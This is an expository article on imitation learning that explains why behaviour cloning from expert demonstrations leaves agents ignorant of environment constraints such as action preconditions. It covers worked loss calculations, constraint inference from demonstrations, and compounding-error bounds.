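# Why imitating experts leaves an agent ignorant of its environment's constraints, and how exploration data fills the gaps

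## What does an agent learn when it copies an expert?

Imitation learning is a form of machine learning in which a system learns a task from recorded demonstrations. Its simplest form is behaviour cloning. Researchers collect pairs of situations and expert actions, then train a model to produce the expert's action in each situation, much as they would train it to label photographs. Robots, driving systems and many of the language models that now operate websites, databases and command lines have learned this way. *A Survey of Imitation Learning* (Zare, Kebria and colleagues, 2023) describes two advantages. People can often demonstrate a skill that they could not program, and behaviour cloning requires no knowledge of the environment's dynamics, the rules by which an action changes things. The second advantage is also a weakness, because an agent trained without those rules may never learn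 them and can then choose actions that its environment does not allow.

### A robot with two full hands

Suppose a simulated household robot has to move a cup, a plate and a glass from the kitchen table to the sink. It has already picked up the cup and the plate. If it now tries to grab the glass, the simulator rejects the action, because the robot can hold only two objects at once. *E2CL* (Wang, Leong and colleagues, 2024) uses this limit as an example of the physical facts that language models lack when they enter a new environment trained only on general text.

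The agent is the program that chooses the robot's moves, and the simulated home is its environment. The state is everything that is true of the home at one moment, including where each object is, which doors are open, and what the robot holds. The agent usually receives only part of the state, called an observation, such as a list of nearby objects. An action is one step that the agent can order, like *grab glass*, and a trajectory is the sequence of observations and actions over a whole task. The policy is the rule the agent uses to pick its next action from what it has seen so far, and π(a|s) is the probability that the policy picks action a in situation s. Since the agent rarely has the full state, s often stands for the instruction plus everything the agent has done and observed so far.

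A language model can serve as the policy because a policy's inputs and outputs can be written as text. The prompt contains the task, the permitted actions and the history. The model writes the next action, and a program executes it and adds the result to the prompt. *Test-Time Mixture of World Models for Embodied Agents in Dynamic Environments* (2026) gives a typical example. The prompt places the model in the middle of a room with an armchair and a coffee table, and the task is to put a pillow in the armchair. The model must respond with one of ten skills, including *go to*, *take*, *open* and *heat*. A list of skills like this doesn't specify when each one works.

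### Who the experts are

When the experts are people, their demonstrations are often flawed. For the household simulator *VirtualHome*, Puig, Ra and colleagues (2018) asked crowd workers to describe everyday activities and then translate the descriptions into programs for a robot. "Watch TV" becomes five steps: walk to the television, switch it on, walk to the sofa, sit, watch. The workers produced 2,821 programs. Other workers rated a sample of 100 and judged that 64% were complete, 28% lacked a minor step and 8% lacked a crucial one, such as filling a glass before drinking from it. In *WebShop*, Yao, Chen and colleagues (2022) collected over 1,600 human demonstrations of online shopping. Even the best workers, whom they labelled experts, fully satisfied the shopping request only about 60% of the time.

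Other experts are scripts. *ALFWorld* (Shridhar, Yuan and colleagues, 2020) uses a rule-based expert that splits a task such as heating an object into subgoals (find it, pick it up, find the microwave, and so on) and works through them in order. *ScienceWorld* (Wang, Jansen and colleagues, 2022) has 30 hand-coded scripts for simulated science experiments, which follow only the standard solution. The script for boiling water always uses a stove, although the simulator also allows a campfire, so an agent that copies it gets no evidence about whether a campfire would work.

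The third source is a stronger model. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Agent Learning via Early Experience*, note that many trajectories now come from capable language models that follow workflows designed by people. Copying machine-made trajectories can teach a great deal. Pi, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities*, had agents work through command-line tasks and trained smaller models on the records. After training, their 32-billion-parameter model solved 27.4% of a standard set of terminal tasks, up from 3.4%. Behaviour cloning therefore teaches an agent what to do, but how much the agent can work out from that about what it cannot do is an open question.

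### The training loss, worked by hand

Behaviour cloning cuts the expert trajectories into N pairs, each consisting of a situation s and the action a that the expert took there. Training adjusts the model's parameters θ to make the following quantity, the loss, as small as possible:

L(θ) = − Σ log π_θ(a_i | s_i), with the sum running over the N expert pairs.

If the policy gives the expert's action a probability of 1, that pair adds nothing to the loss. The lower the probability, the more the pair adds.

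Return to the robot at the table with the cup and the plate in its hands. In the expert trajectory the next action is *walk to sink*. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the untrained policy spreads its probability over four actions:

| Next action | What would happen | Probability before | Probability after one step |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| walk to sink (expert's choice) | works | 0.20 | 0.44 |
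| grab glass | rejected, both hands are full | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| put plate on table | works, but undoes earlier progress | 0.20 | 0.16 |
| walk to fridge | works, to no purpose | 0.10 | 0.09 |

A language model writes an action in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, so the action's probability is the product of each token's probability given the tokens before it. Here *walk* has a probability of 0.3, and *sink* rather than *fridge* then has a probability of two-thirds, so the action's probability is 0.2. The loss on this pair is −log 0.2, or about 1.61 with natural logarithms.

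We can calculate the effect of one training step by treating each of the four actions as a single option. The policy gives each action a raw score and converts the scores into probabilities with the softmax function, which exponentiates every score and divides by the sum of the results. A gradient step of size 1 on the loss raises the score of the expert's action by one minus its probability and lowers the score of every other action by that action's own probability. *Walk to sink* therefore gains 0.8, while the others lose 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1. The last column of the table shows the new probabilities, and the loss on the pair falls to about 0.81.

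This calculation did not use the second column of the table. *Grab glass* lost the most only because the policy had started out favouring it. If the policy had instead put 0.5 on returning the plate to the table, that action would have lost more, even though it is possible. Every number would also have been the same if the simulator had allowed robots to carry three things.

At the end of training, the loss still doesn't distinguish actions that fail from actions that work. Suppose two policies both give the expert's action, *walk to sink*, a probability of 0.9. One puts the remaining 0.1 on grabbing the glass, which always fails, and the other puts it on setting down the plate, which always works. Both policies have a loss of about 0.105 on this state-action pair, because the formula contains only the probability of the expert's action. Other actions affect the loss only because probabilities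 have to add up to one.

The next state is also missing from the formula. In a language-model agent, the observation that followed the expert's action appears in the prompt for the next step. But the loss doesn't reward predicting it, and the observation shows only the result of the expert's action. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the agent never observes the outcome of a non-expert action.

A well-trained clone may still act as if it knew that it can hold only two objects. In every trajectory, the expert walks off or puts something down when both hands are full, so a policy that reproduces this will rarely reach for a third object in familiar situations. But the data don't show whether grabbing a third object is impossible or the expert just happens not to do it. This matters when the agent drifts into situations that no expert trajectory contains, where one mistake can lead to more.

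### What an environment forbids

An environment constraint is a fact about the environment that determines whether an action works or what it does. The most common kind is a precondition, which must hold in a state for a given action to succeed there. *SCOPE* (2026), a system for robot planning, includes VirtualHome's rules in a formal planning language. In these rules, *grab* has three preconditions: the object is of a kind that the robot can pick up, the robot is at the object, and at least one of its hands is free. Grabbing fills the right hand or, if that is already full, the left. The robot therefore can't hold more than two objects, because two grabs fill both hands and a third requires a free one. This limit isn't written as a separate rule in the file.

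Most preconditions are mundane. In the VirtualHome rules that *Structured Self-Consistency* (2026) lists, the robot can open only what is closed and switch on only what is off, and it must stand next to an object to do either. But there are many preconditions, and *CAPE* (2022) sorts the simulator's precondition errors into 22 types.

Constraints also vary between environments that look alike. *Bridging Learned Visual Perception and Symbolic Belief-Space Planning via Probabilistic Grounding* (2026) gives the rules for a different simulated household, where the agent must be holding nothing before it can grasp an object. The robot in the running example would get stuck there at the plate. Grasping in that household also takes effect only if the object is within reach, so when an empty-handed agent grasps at something too far away, it meets the stated precondition but nothing happens. An agent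 cannot work out which of these two households it is in from general knowledge about hands and tables.

Expert trajectories make it hard to tell which actions are impossible and which are merely forbidden, because a good expert avoids both. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) gives customer-service agents a set of database tools and a written rulebook. The tools enforce some of the restrictions. An agent that tries to charge a payment method missing from the customer's profile, for example, gets an error that the payment was not found. Other restrictions appear only in the rulebook. The airline's free baggage allowance depends on membership status and cabin class, but the agent itself enters the number of bags the customer has to pay for, and the booking tool does not check that number against the rulebook.

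The distinction matters for any method that lets an agent try things out. An agent that tries to grab a third object gets an error it can learn from. But if it undercharges for baggage, the action succeeds and the environment's response doesn't show that anything was wrong, so the agent has to learn the rule from the rulebook, a person or a score at the end. Strictly speaking, only the "cannot" kind are environment constraints.

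### Learning from reward instead

The main alternative to copying is reinforcement learning. Santana (2025) explains in *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* that a demonstration shows the agent how to do the task, whereas a reward only rates what the agent did. The agent acts, receives a number, and training makes highly rated behaviour more likely. The agent therefore encounters rejected actions, but if the only reward comes at the end of a long task, it may get little indication of which action was at fault.

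One widely used method is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for training a model on mathematics. The policy attempts the same task several times, and each attempt's score is its reward minus the group's average reward, usually divided by the group's standard deviation. If one attempt in four succeeds, with rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0, the success scores about +1.73 and each failure about −0.58. If all four fail, their rewards are equal and give the policy no direction for improvement.

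Researchers often report results as pass@k, the share of tasks that at least one of k independent attempts solves. If c of n recorded attempts at a task succeed, the standard estimate for that task is 1 − C(n−c, k)/C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts out of n. With two successes in eight attempts, pass@1 is 0.25 and pass@4 is about 0.79. A policy with a high pass@k usually solves a task within k attempts, but it may still fail most individual attempts.

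### The test environments

Research on this subject often uses the same few environments. They differ in what they return when an action fails, and this feedback limits what an agent can learn from its errors.

- VirtualHome is a simulated home for everyday chores. In the setup that Wang, Leong and colleagues use, a rejected action returns a message giving the reason, for example that the robot is not close to the door.
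- ALFWorld offers six types of household task in text form, matched to a visual simulator. A failed action returns only "Nothing happens".
- ScienceWorld has 30 kinds of primary-school science task in text form, such as finding out whether a metal fork conducts electricity.
- WebShop is a mock online shop with 1.18 million real products, where the agent must buy an item that fits a written request. It can search only from the search page.
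- Sokoban is a puzzle on a grid. The player pushes boxes onto marked squares and cannot pull them, so one bad push can make the puzzle unsolvable.
- τ-bench simulates customer service for a shop and an airline. Its successor, τ²-bench, adds a telecoms setting in which, as *MUA-RL* (2025) describes, the customer can operate tools too.
- Software tasks, such as those in SWE-bench, require the agent to repair a fault in an existing body of code, and automated tests check the repair.
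- Terminal tasks take place on a command line. Terminal-Bench 2.0 has 89 of them, each in its own isolated container, and the standard agent described in *Toward Generalist Autonomous Research via Hypothesis-Tree Refinement* (2026) works by sending keystrokes.

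## Which constraints do expert trajectories leave unseen?

An environment can be thought of as an enormous table with one row for every state and one column for every action. Each cell holds the result of taking that action in that state, which may be a new state or a rejection. An expert trajectory fills one cell in each row it visits.

Expert trajectories therefore leave two kinds of gap. They contain no data on states the expert never visited, and in the states it did visit, they omit every action it didn't try. *CAPE* counts over 50,000 possible pairings of actions with objects in VirtualHome, so a single expert step leaves tens of thousands of them untried in that state.

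If an action always has the same result in the same state, repeating a demonstration reveals no new constraints. Suppose an expert stands at the kitchen table with both hands full a thousand times and walks to the sink every time. The last 999 visits add no information about what other actions would do. A less predictable expert would sometimes put the plate back down, which would show the result of a second action. But competent experts vary their behaviour only among actions that work, so their trajectories still don't show what happens when an agent with full hands tries to grab a third object.

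### Rare constraints and avoided ones

Some constraints are missing from a set of demonstrations only because they seldom come up. If the door between the kitchen and the bedroom is nearly always open, a hundred demonstrations may include no closed door, while ten thousand probably include several, and in those the expert opens the door before walking through. Rarer states take more demonstrations to capture.

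Collecting more demonstrations doesn't reveal the two-object limit. Competent experts reach the limit all the time but never try to grab a third object, so there are no third grabs in a hundred demonstrations or in ten thousand. The larger collection does let the agent copy what experts do at a closed door, but it still doesn't show what happens to a robot that walks straight at one.

An agent could learn about constraints from experts' mistakes, but dataset builders tend to remove those mistakes, which is sensible if the aim is to copy the data. The household programs that Wang, Leong and colleagues use for training all run in VirtualHome without an error, and the team also dropped low-quality tasks.

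In action-model learning, where the goal is to infer the rules of actions from records of their use, successful examples can quickly stop showing anything new. In *Action Model Learning with Guarantees*, Aineto and Scala (2024) had a planning program solve 20 random problems in each of four standard test domains and saved every step of the solutions. In the original versions of the domains, no new kinds of successful step appeared after the second problem.

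### Eight kinds of error in a simulated home

Wang, Leong and colleagues sort VirtualHome's error messages into eight classes.

| Error class | Example | Why expert data tend to omit it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unflipped Boolean state | opening a door that is already open | The expert can see that the door is open and has no reason to touch it. |
| Missing object | pouring milk without holding the carton | The expert picks up the carton first. |
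| Enclosed object | grabbing a glass inside a closed cupboard | The expert opens the cupboard first, or finds it open. |
| Invalid action | pulling the ceiling | No household task calls for it. |
| Over-occupied agent | grabbing a glass with both hands full | The expert makes a second trip, and many tasks never fill both hands. |
| Agent proximity | opening a door from across the room | The expert walks to things before using them. |
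| Object availability | grabbing a cup in a home that has none | The expert's programs name only objects that exist. |
| Others | walking while seated | The expert stands up first. |

The last class covers whatever the other classes leave out. Its example comes from the longer list in *CAPE*, which also includes putting something on a surface that is already full.

*CAPE* grades each class of precondition error in VirtualHome from 1 to 4 by how hard it is to repair. Trying to move an immovable object gets a 1 because the agent can skip the step. Having no free hand gets a 4 because the agent has to work out what it is holding, find somewhere to put it and walk there. Experts who plan ahead seldom need such repairs, so their trajectories contain few examples to copy.

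### What successes can and cannot rule out

Aineto and Scala's account makes the gap exact. They describe a state s as a list of facts, each true or false, and a precondition as a set of facts that must all hold. A positive demonstration (s, a, s′) records that action a worked in state s and led to s′. A negative demonstration (s, a, ⊥) records that the action failed. For each action, the learner keeps every hypothesis h about its preconditions that fits the record so far:

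- after a success in s, keep h only if h ⊆ s, meaning that everything h requires was true;
- after a failure in s, keep h only if h ⊄ s, meaning that something h requires was false.

The surviving hypotheses lie between two extremes. The strictest requires every fact that was true in all the successful cases. If the robot once grabs a cup in the dark, "the light is on" drops out of this hypothesis. The loosest hypothesis requires nothing, so it predicts that the action always works. Every success fits that prediction, so only a failure can rule it out.

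An agent could adopt the strictest hypothesis about which actions are possible. If the method's assumptions hold, it will then never attempt an impossible action, but it will refuse many that would have worked. Aineto and Scala compared this cautious approach with a permissive one that also learns from failures. They obtained the failures by trying random actions in the states that the planner's solutions passed through, which can reveal whether untried actions are possible in states already visited. In a block-stacking domain, this produced 882 failures to go with 66 successes. The permissive models generally did better early in learning and the cautious ones later overtook them, though neither was ahead in every domain. An agent can therefore do quite well by learning from successes alone, provided that it can do without actions it has no evidence for.

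### Thirty-two rules for grabbing

Take the action *grab*, and suppose that five things were true every time an expert grabbed something:

- the object was of a kind that the robot can pick up;
- the robot was at the object;
- at least one hand was free;
- the robot was facing the object;
- the light was on.

Each of these may or may not be a real precondition, so there are 2⁵ = 32 possible rules, from "all five are necessary" to "grabbing always works". All 32 predict that every expert grab would succeed, so no number of additional grabs under the same conditions would rule any of them out.

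Five experiments are enough to determine which of the five conditions are required, if each experiment makes one condition false and leaves the other four true. Suppose the true rule is the one in the VirtualHome file described earlier, which requires only the first three.

| The one condition made false | Result | Conclusion | Rules left |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The robot tries to grab the sink | rejected | the kind of object matters | 16 |
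| The robot is across the room | rejected | the robot must be at the object | 8 |
| Both hands are full | rejected | a hand must be free | 4 |
| The robot has its back to the object | works | facing the object is unnecessary | 2 |
| The light is off | works | the light is irrelevant | 1 |

Under any rule that doesn't require a free hand, the third experiment would succeed, because every other condition is met. The rejection eliminates all those rules, which are half of the ones remaining. No series of fewer than five accept-or-reject experiments can guarantee finding the correct rule, because four experiments have only 16 possible patterns of outcomes and there are 32 rules to tell apart.

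An agent learns less from an uncontrolled failure. If the robot is across the room with both hands full and its grab fails, the failure eliminates only the eight rules that require neither proximity nor a free hand, and 24 remain. The wording of an error message therefore matters. A message that the robot has no free hand identifies one unmet condition, whereas ALFWorld's "Nothing happens" leaves the agent to work out the cause.

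The result depends on several assumptions. One is that the preconditions are conjunctive, meaning that all of them are necessary. Suppose instead that a robot can pick something up if it has a free hand or a basket, and every expert had both. Filling its hands alone causes no failure, and neither does taking away only the basket, so the experiments suggest that the robot needs neither. But with full hands and no basket, it can't pick anything up.

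Outcomes must also be deterministic. If a gripper slips one time in ten, a single failure proves little, though three in a row would happen by chance only once in a thousand. The experimenter must be able to see all the conditions and vary them separately, which is difficult if, say, the light and the robot's power supply share a switch.

Finally, the list of candidates must include the real preconditions. Aineto and Scala point out that a learner can sometimes detect a bad list, because the results contradict one another and rule out every hypothesis. But if a missing condition is true in every experiment, the learner can't detect the omission from the results.

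### What a model concludes from successes alone

All 32 rules may fit a neural network's training data equally well. The network doesn't keep a list of them, and which one it ends up acting on depends on its earlier training and on how it generalises. Wang, Zhai and colleagues (2026) show one possible outcome in *VIDEAS*. They trained language models to work out an action's preconditions, check them against a description of the scene and predict the effects, using text that a stronger model produced from videos of robots successfully completing tasks.

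The team then created failures by deleting a step that a later step relied on. For example, if the robot never grasps the cup, it can't place the cup on the shelf. About 2,400 of the 34,000 training samples came from these failures. One part of the test used 25 robot programs to check whether a model detects unmet preconditions, and another used 25 programs with no fault.

| Version of Qwen3.5-9B | Unmet-precondition programs judged correctly | Sound programs judged correctly |
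| --- | --- | --- |
| before this training | 72% | 32% |
| trained on successes only | 48% | 92% |
| trained on successes and failures | 96% | 92% |

Training on successes alone made the model worse at spotting unmet preconditions than it was before training. The last column shows that the original model misjudged most of the sound programs, so part of its 72% probably came from a general tendency to label programs as faulty. Success-only training overcorrected this tendency, and the resulting model predicted that nearly everything would work. That is close to the laxest hypothesis, which successes can never rule out.

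The samples are small enough that each program counts for four percentage points, but two other models showed the same pattern. Llama-3.1-8B's score on unmet preconditions fell from 76% to 28% after training on only successes, and reached 96% when failures were included. These models judge actions but don't choose them, so the experiment doesn't measure how often a behaviour clone would attempt an impossible action.

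### Auditing a demonstration set

The same reasoning gives a procedure for checking what a set of demonstrations can teach about an action.

1. Choose one action, such as *grab*, and collect every state in which the expert took it.
2. List the conditions that might matter. The environment's manual and its error messages are good sources, and the eight classes above serve as a checklist.
3. For each condition, look for a case where it was false and the action still worked. One such case shows that the condition is unnecessary. If k conditions have no such case, 2ᵏ rules fit the successes.
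4. For each condition still open, look for a failure in which it was the only one that was false. One such failure shows that the condition is necessary. In a purely expert dataset there will be none.
5. For whatever remains open, search the whole dataset for states where that condition was false and the others were true, whatever the expert did there.

The last step of the audit determines what to do next. If the recordings include 140 moments when the expert stood facing the glass with both hands full and the light on, but never tried the grab, an experimenter can restore one of those moments in the simulator and try it. If no recording takes place in the dark, the gap is an unvisited state, which someone has to create first. The audit can thus produce a short list of experiments, some of which need only a saved state and one extra action.

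A language model can help list the candidates in step 2, but it may leave some out. Wang, Zhai and colleagues had people check 135 actions from their dataset, and the reviewers accepted 98% of the preconditions. Most of the mistakes were omissions. For the action of putting a scouring pad on a counter, for example, the model listed holding the pad but not having the counter within the gripper's reach.

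### Reading constraints from avoided shortcuts

An expert's choice is also evidence about the actions the expert didn't take, if the observer knows the expert's goal and the penalty for each action. For example, an expert who takes a detour probably had a reason to avoid the direct route. The argument so far is too pessimistic in such cases because it treats a choice as evidence about the chosen action only.

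If the robot could carry the cup, the plate and the glass together, it could finish in seven actions: three grabs, one walk to the sink and three placements. The expert instead carries the cup and the plate first, then comes back for the glass, which takes nine actions. If every demonstration includes this extra trip, an observer who knows that the expert wants to save steps can conclude that something rules out the shorter plan.

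Chou, Berenson and Ozay (2018) use this idea in *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations*. Given the cost function, the rules of motion and a near-optimal demonstration, they generate lower-cost trajectories that would reach the same goal. The expert did not take these, so each must break some unknown constraint.

Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turn the idea into probabilities. They assume that the expert chooses a trajectory ξ with probability

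P(ξ) = e^R(ξ) / Z,

where R(ξ) is the trajectory's total reward and Z is the sum of e^R over all feasible trajectories. Suppose that each action costs 1 and that the one-trip and two-trip plans are the only options. Without a constraint, the expert would pick the two-trip plan with probability 1/(1 + e²), or about 12%. Seeing it ten times out of ten would have a probability of less than one in a billion. If a constraint rules out the one-trip plan, the probability is 1. Scobee and Sastry look for the constraint that removes as much probability as possible from trajectories nobody demonstrated, without ruling out any that somebody did.

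In a small example by Chou and colleagues, some cells of a 25-cell grid form a forbidden U shape. There are 2²⁵, or about 34 million, possible sets of forbidden cells. Four demonstrations cover 17 cells and so prove them safe, which leaves 2⁸ = 256 possibilities. Adding the paths that the expert avoided, even though they would have scored better on its objective, reduces these to three.

The number of possible explanations can't fall below three. Two cells remain in doubt, and every informative shortcut that crosses one also crosses the other, so the observer learns that at least one is forbidden but not whether it is the first, the second or both. Chou and colleagues prove a more general limit for movement in discrete steps. The observer can identify with certainty only the outer layer of a forbidden region, which is as thick as the longest possible step. Any path that goes deeper has to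 land in that layer first, so the observer can't tell whether the deeper states are forbidden too.

### Where the inference is ambiguous

When an expert avoids a shortcut, the trajectory shows that something is in the way, but it may not show what. The extra trip to the sink is consistent with a limit of two objects, a weight limit, or a rule that glasses must be carried separately. Demonstrations of other tasks can narrow this down. If an expert also makes a second trip for three spoons, a weight limit becomes a poor explanation.

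The problem is bigger when breaking the constraint would not help the expert. Scobee and Sastry tested their method on a grid where agents travel from the bottom-left corner to the bottom-right and may not move diagonally up and to the left. The method found other constraints but missed this one, because an agent heading right would almost never make that move even if it were allowed.

An observer who knows the costs can therefore infer only some of the household constraints from expert behavior. Opening a door from across the room would save a walk, and grabbing a glass through a closed cupboard would save opening it, so the observer can infer that neither works. Opening a door that is already open or pulling the ceiling would gain nothing, so experts would avoid both even if the simulator allowed them. This gap matters in practice because a confused agent may try such actions anyway. Wang,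 Leong and colleagues found that failed attempts of this kind (their "unflipped Boolean state") were one of the two most frequent execution errors on unfamiliar tasks, along with proximity errors.

An observer can also infer too many constraints. If any set of states and actions can count as a constraint, the best-scoring answer forbids everything the expert didn't do. Scobee and Sastry avoid this by adding simple constraints one at a time and stopping when the next one explains little more. They tested the method on recordings of 16 volunteers walking around an obstacle. It located the obstacle, but it missed some squares that the obstacle covered and marked three squares of open floor as forbidden. A looser stopping threshold would have caught more of the obstacle but risked more false alarms. *Uncertainty-Aware Constraint Learning for Adaptive Safe Motion Planning from Demonstrations*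 (2020) is more cautious and labels a state as guaranteed unsafe only if every constraint that fits the demonstrations marks it as unsafe.

All of this assumes we know the expert's goal. The expert may carry two things at a time for fear of breaking the glass. Liu, Xu and colleagues note in *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) that many combinations of rewards and constraints can explain the same demonstrations, so methods in this field usually assume the reward is known. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (2025) still makes that assumption.

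Even with a known reward, the inference does not distinguish what an agent cannot do from what it is not allowed to do. In Scobee and Sastry's example, a car never exceeds 100 km/h because of a speed limit and never accelerates above 4 m/s² because its engine is too weak. Their definition puts both limits in the same category.

This reasoning is also somewhat circular, because listing the plans that an expert avoided despite their scoring better on the task's objective requires knowing how actions change the environment, apart from the missing constraint. Chou and colleagues assume these dynamics are known. Many later methods alternate between guessing a constraint and training a policy that obeys it, until the policy behaves like the expert. Liu and colleagues describe this process as using experience from the environment as well as the expert demonstrations.

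### What text has already taught the model

A language model's training text includes many descriptions of kitchens, from which it can learn that people open fridges before taking out the milk and that nobody pulls ceilings. This knowledge can favour some of the 32 grabbing rules before the first demonstration. For example, descriptions of hands and cups give the model good reason to favour rules in which proximity matters and the light doesn't.

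General knowledge alone doesn't guarantee workable plans, though. When Wang, Leong and colleagues prompted GPT-4o, a 2024 model, to plan VirtualHome tasks without further training, only 16% of its plans for the test tasks ran without an error. They observed that its actions often looked reasonable but broke the simulator's physical rules. The figure depends heavily on the set-up. *CAPE* used the same planning method with an older model on different tasks, and about 73% of the plans ran.

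The errors in that experiment suggest where text misleads. Of the 192 errors *CAPE* recorded, 51% occurred because the robot wasn't holding the object it was trying to use, and another 11% because it was sitting down. Written instructions are a plausible cause, since a recipe mentions pouring the milk but not picking up the carton. The planner also guessed objects' locations from the wording of the task and assumed they were within easy reach. Its plan for keeping the cats inside while the door was open failed because the door was closed at the start.

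Newer models know more, but they still have difficulty with rules specific to one environment. In VirtualHome, for example, opening a door that is already open is an error, though it is harmless in a real house. Expert demonstrations may not correct a model's mistaken assumptions about such rules. In the household described earlier, a robot must hold nothing before it grasps an object, so expert trajectories would show it empty-handed before every grasp. Nothing in them would contradict a model's assumption that one free hand is enough.

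## How much does the missing coverage cost, and when is copying enough?

Ignorance of a constraint does an agent no harm if the agent never reaches a situation where the constraint matters. The harm from missing coverage therefore depends on how often a clone leaves the expert's path and how much it loses after leaving. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, proved that the loss can grow with the square of the task's length. Later work has found conditions under which the loss grows much more slowly, and others under which it grows faster.

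### One slip at the fridge

Suppose that in every demonstration the household robot arrives at an open fridge with empty hands and takes out the milk. The clone, carrying the cup and the plate, should walk to the sink but walks to the fridge instead. No demonstration shows a robot there with full hands. The nearest match is a robot with empty hands, so the clone outputs *grab milk*, and the simulator rejects the action.

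The robot is still at the fridge and its hands are still full. The only change is an error message in the prompt, and the expert trajectories contain no error messages. The clone may well order *grab milk* again and keep doing so until it runs out of steps. An expert in the same spot would waste one step and then walk to the sink. A clone that knew about the two-object limit could at least rule out grabbing the milk again.

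Covariate shift is the difference between the states a policy was trained on and the states it meets when it acts by itself. *Feedback in Imitation Learning* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) illustrates it with a self-driving car. Human drivers who are braking usually keep braking, so a policy that receives its previous action as an input can learn to repeat it. If the car then brakes by mistake, that input leads the policy to brake again. A language-model agent could fall into the same loop, because its prompt contains its own earlier actions.

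### Where the square comes from

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give the result in its usual form. A task has T steps, each of which costs between 0 and 1, and J(π) is the expected total cost of policy π. The clone disagrees with the expert π* with probability ε, averaged over the states that the expert visits. Then

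J(π) ≤ J(π*) + T²ε.

For an expert that always takes the same action in the same state, the bound follows in four steps.

1. Start the clone and the expert in the same state, and let chance events turn out the same way for both. As long as the clone picks the expert's actions, the two pass through identical states.
2. Let ε_t be the probability that the clone disagrees with the expert in the state the expert reaches at step t. The probability that the clone first leaves the path at step t is then at most ε_t.
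3. After that, the clone may be in states the data never showed. Assume the worst, which is that it pays 1 at every remaining step while the expert pays nothing. The loss is T − t + 1, which is at most T.
4. Multiply each probability by the largest possible loss and add up. Since ε is the average of the ε_t, they sum to Tε, and the total is at most T × Tε = T²ε.

With ε = 0.01 and T = 50, the clone can incur up to 25 units of extra cost. If each mistake added one unit and had no further consequences, the expected extra cost would be 50 × 0.01 = 0.5.

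The expected loss reaches the full 25 units only if the mistakes come early. An average error rate of 1% over 50 steps could mean a 50% chance of error at the first step and none afterwards, in which case half of all runs would lose all 50 units. If the error rate is instead 1% at every step, the first error comes at step t with probability 0.01 × 0.99^(t−1), and the expected loss is about 10.9 units, still more than twenty times the loss without compounding.

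The assumption in step 3 is often too pessimistic, because many mistakes are easy to correct. Researchers who built on Ross and Bagnell's work measure this with u, the most that a single wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately. At the fridge, u is 1. For an irreversible push in Sokoban, it can be nearly as large as T. Ross and colleagues prove that the extra cost is at most uTε, which is only 0.5 if every mistake in the task is like the one at the fridge.

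But this bound uses a different ε, the clone's error rate in the states that the clone itself visits. At the fridge with full hands, the clone may be wrong every time, so it may fail to recover even when recovery is easy. DAgger, introduced in the same paper, deals with this by asking the expert what to do in the states that the learner reaches.

### Rare states and the number of demonstrations

The derivation took ε as given. Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*, worked out how small ε becomes with N demonstrations, where N now counts whole trajectories. Their clone copies the expert in every state that appears in the data and picks an arbitrary action elsewhere. If the expert always takes the same action in a given state, the clone errs on the expert's path only in states that the N demonstrations missed.

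A situation that arises in a share p of trajectories is absent from N independent ones with probability (1 − p)^N.

| How often the situation arises | Absent from 100 demonstrations | Absent from 1,000 | Absent from 10,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 50 trajectories | 0.13 | under 0.001 | under 0.001 |
| 1 in 500 | 0.82 | 0.135 | under 0.001 |
| 1 in 5,000 | 0.98 | 0.82 | 0.135 |
| never | 1 | 1 | 1 |

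A situation that arises once in 500 trajectories therefore has a probability of 0.998^1000, or about 0.135, of being absent from a thousand demonstrations. It adds to the clone's error rate only if it is missing from the data and then comes up when the clone is running. The probability of both is p(1 − p)^N, here about 0.00027. For any p, this product is at most about 1/(2.7N), because common situations are nearly always in the data and very rare ones hardly ever come up. Summing over all |S| states gives an error rate of at most the order of |S|/N.

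Putting this into the quadratic bound gives an extra cost on the order of |S|T²/N. A task twice as long therefore needs four times as many demonstrations to keep the same bound.

The expert never enters the states in the last row of the table, so they add nothing to ε, which measures errors on the expert's path. They matter only after the clone has left that path. More demonstrations make the clone less likely to end up at the fridge with full hands, but they don't improve what it does there.

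Rajaraman and colleagues also prove that no learning method can beat |S|T²/N in the worst case, even if the learner can act in the environment for N episodes and ask the expert for advice along the way. In a state it has never visited, the learner doesn't know what the expert would do or where any action would lead.

The effect of the second kind of ignorance can be estimated. If the learner knows exactly how every action changes the state, a different method lowers the bound to the order of |S|T^1.5/N. For a 50-step task, that is about seven times lower, leaving constants aside. The method copies the expert wherever the demonstrations show what to do. Elsewhere, it chooses actions so that the states it visits resemble those in a held-back half of the demonstrations. It can do this only because it can calculate where its actions lead. An agent that learned only the two-object limit could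 expect a smaller gain, because complete knowledge of the environment includes far more than a list of preconditions.

### When the length of the task stops mattering

Worst-case examples can be misleading. *Efficient Reductions* relates the clone's cost to ε but does not specify how many demonstrations are needed to reach a given ε. *Provably Breaking the Quadratic Error Compounding Barrier in Imitation Learning, Optimally* (2021) points out that in Ross and Bagnell's worst-case example, the learner needs only one demonstration to match the expert perfectly. The bound is correct, but a sensibly trained clone would not have the error rate that the example assumes.

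Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, prove a much more favourable result for cloning with the log loss, the same loss worked by hand at the start of this subject. Let Π be the set of policies that training can choose from, |Π| the number of policies in it, and R the range of the total reward for a whole task. If the expert is consistent and its policy is in Π, then with probability at least 1 − δ the clone's expected reward falls short of the expert's by at most

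8R · log(2|Π|/δ) / N.

The formula doesn't contain T. Suppose the reward is 1 for completing the task and 0 otherwise, so that R = 1. With a million candidate policies, 1,000 demonstrations and δ = 0.05, the clone's success rate is at most 14 percentage points below the expert's, whether the task takes 50 steps or 5,000. With 10,000 demonstrations, the gap is at most 1.4 points. Foster and colleagues extend the result to infinite sets, such as the possible settings of a neural network, by measuring each set's complexity differently.

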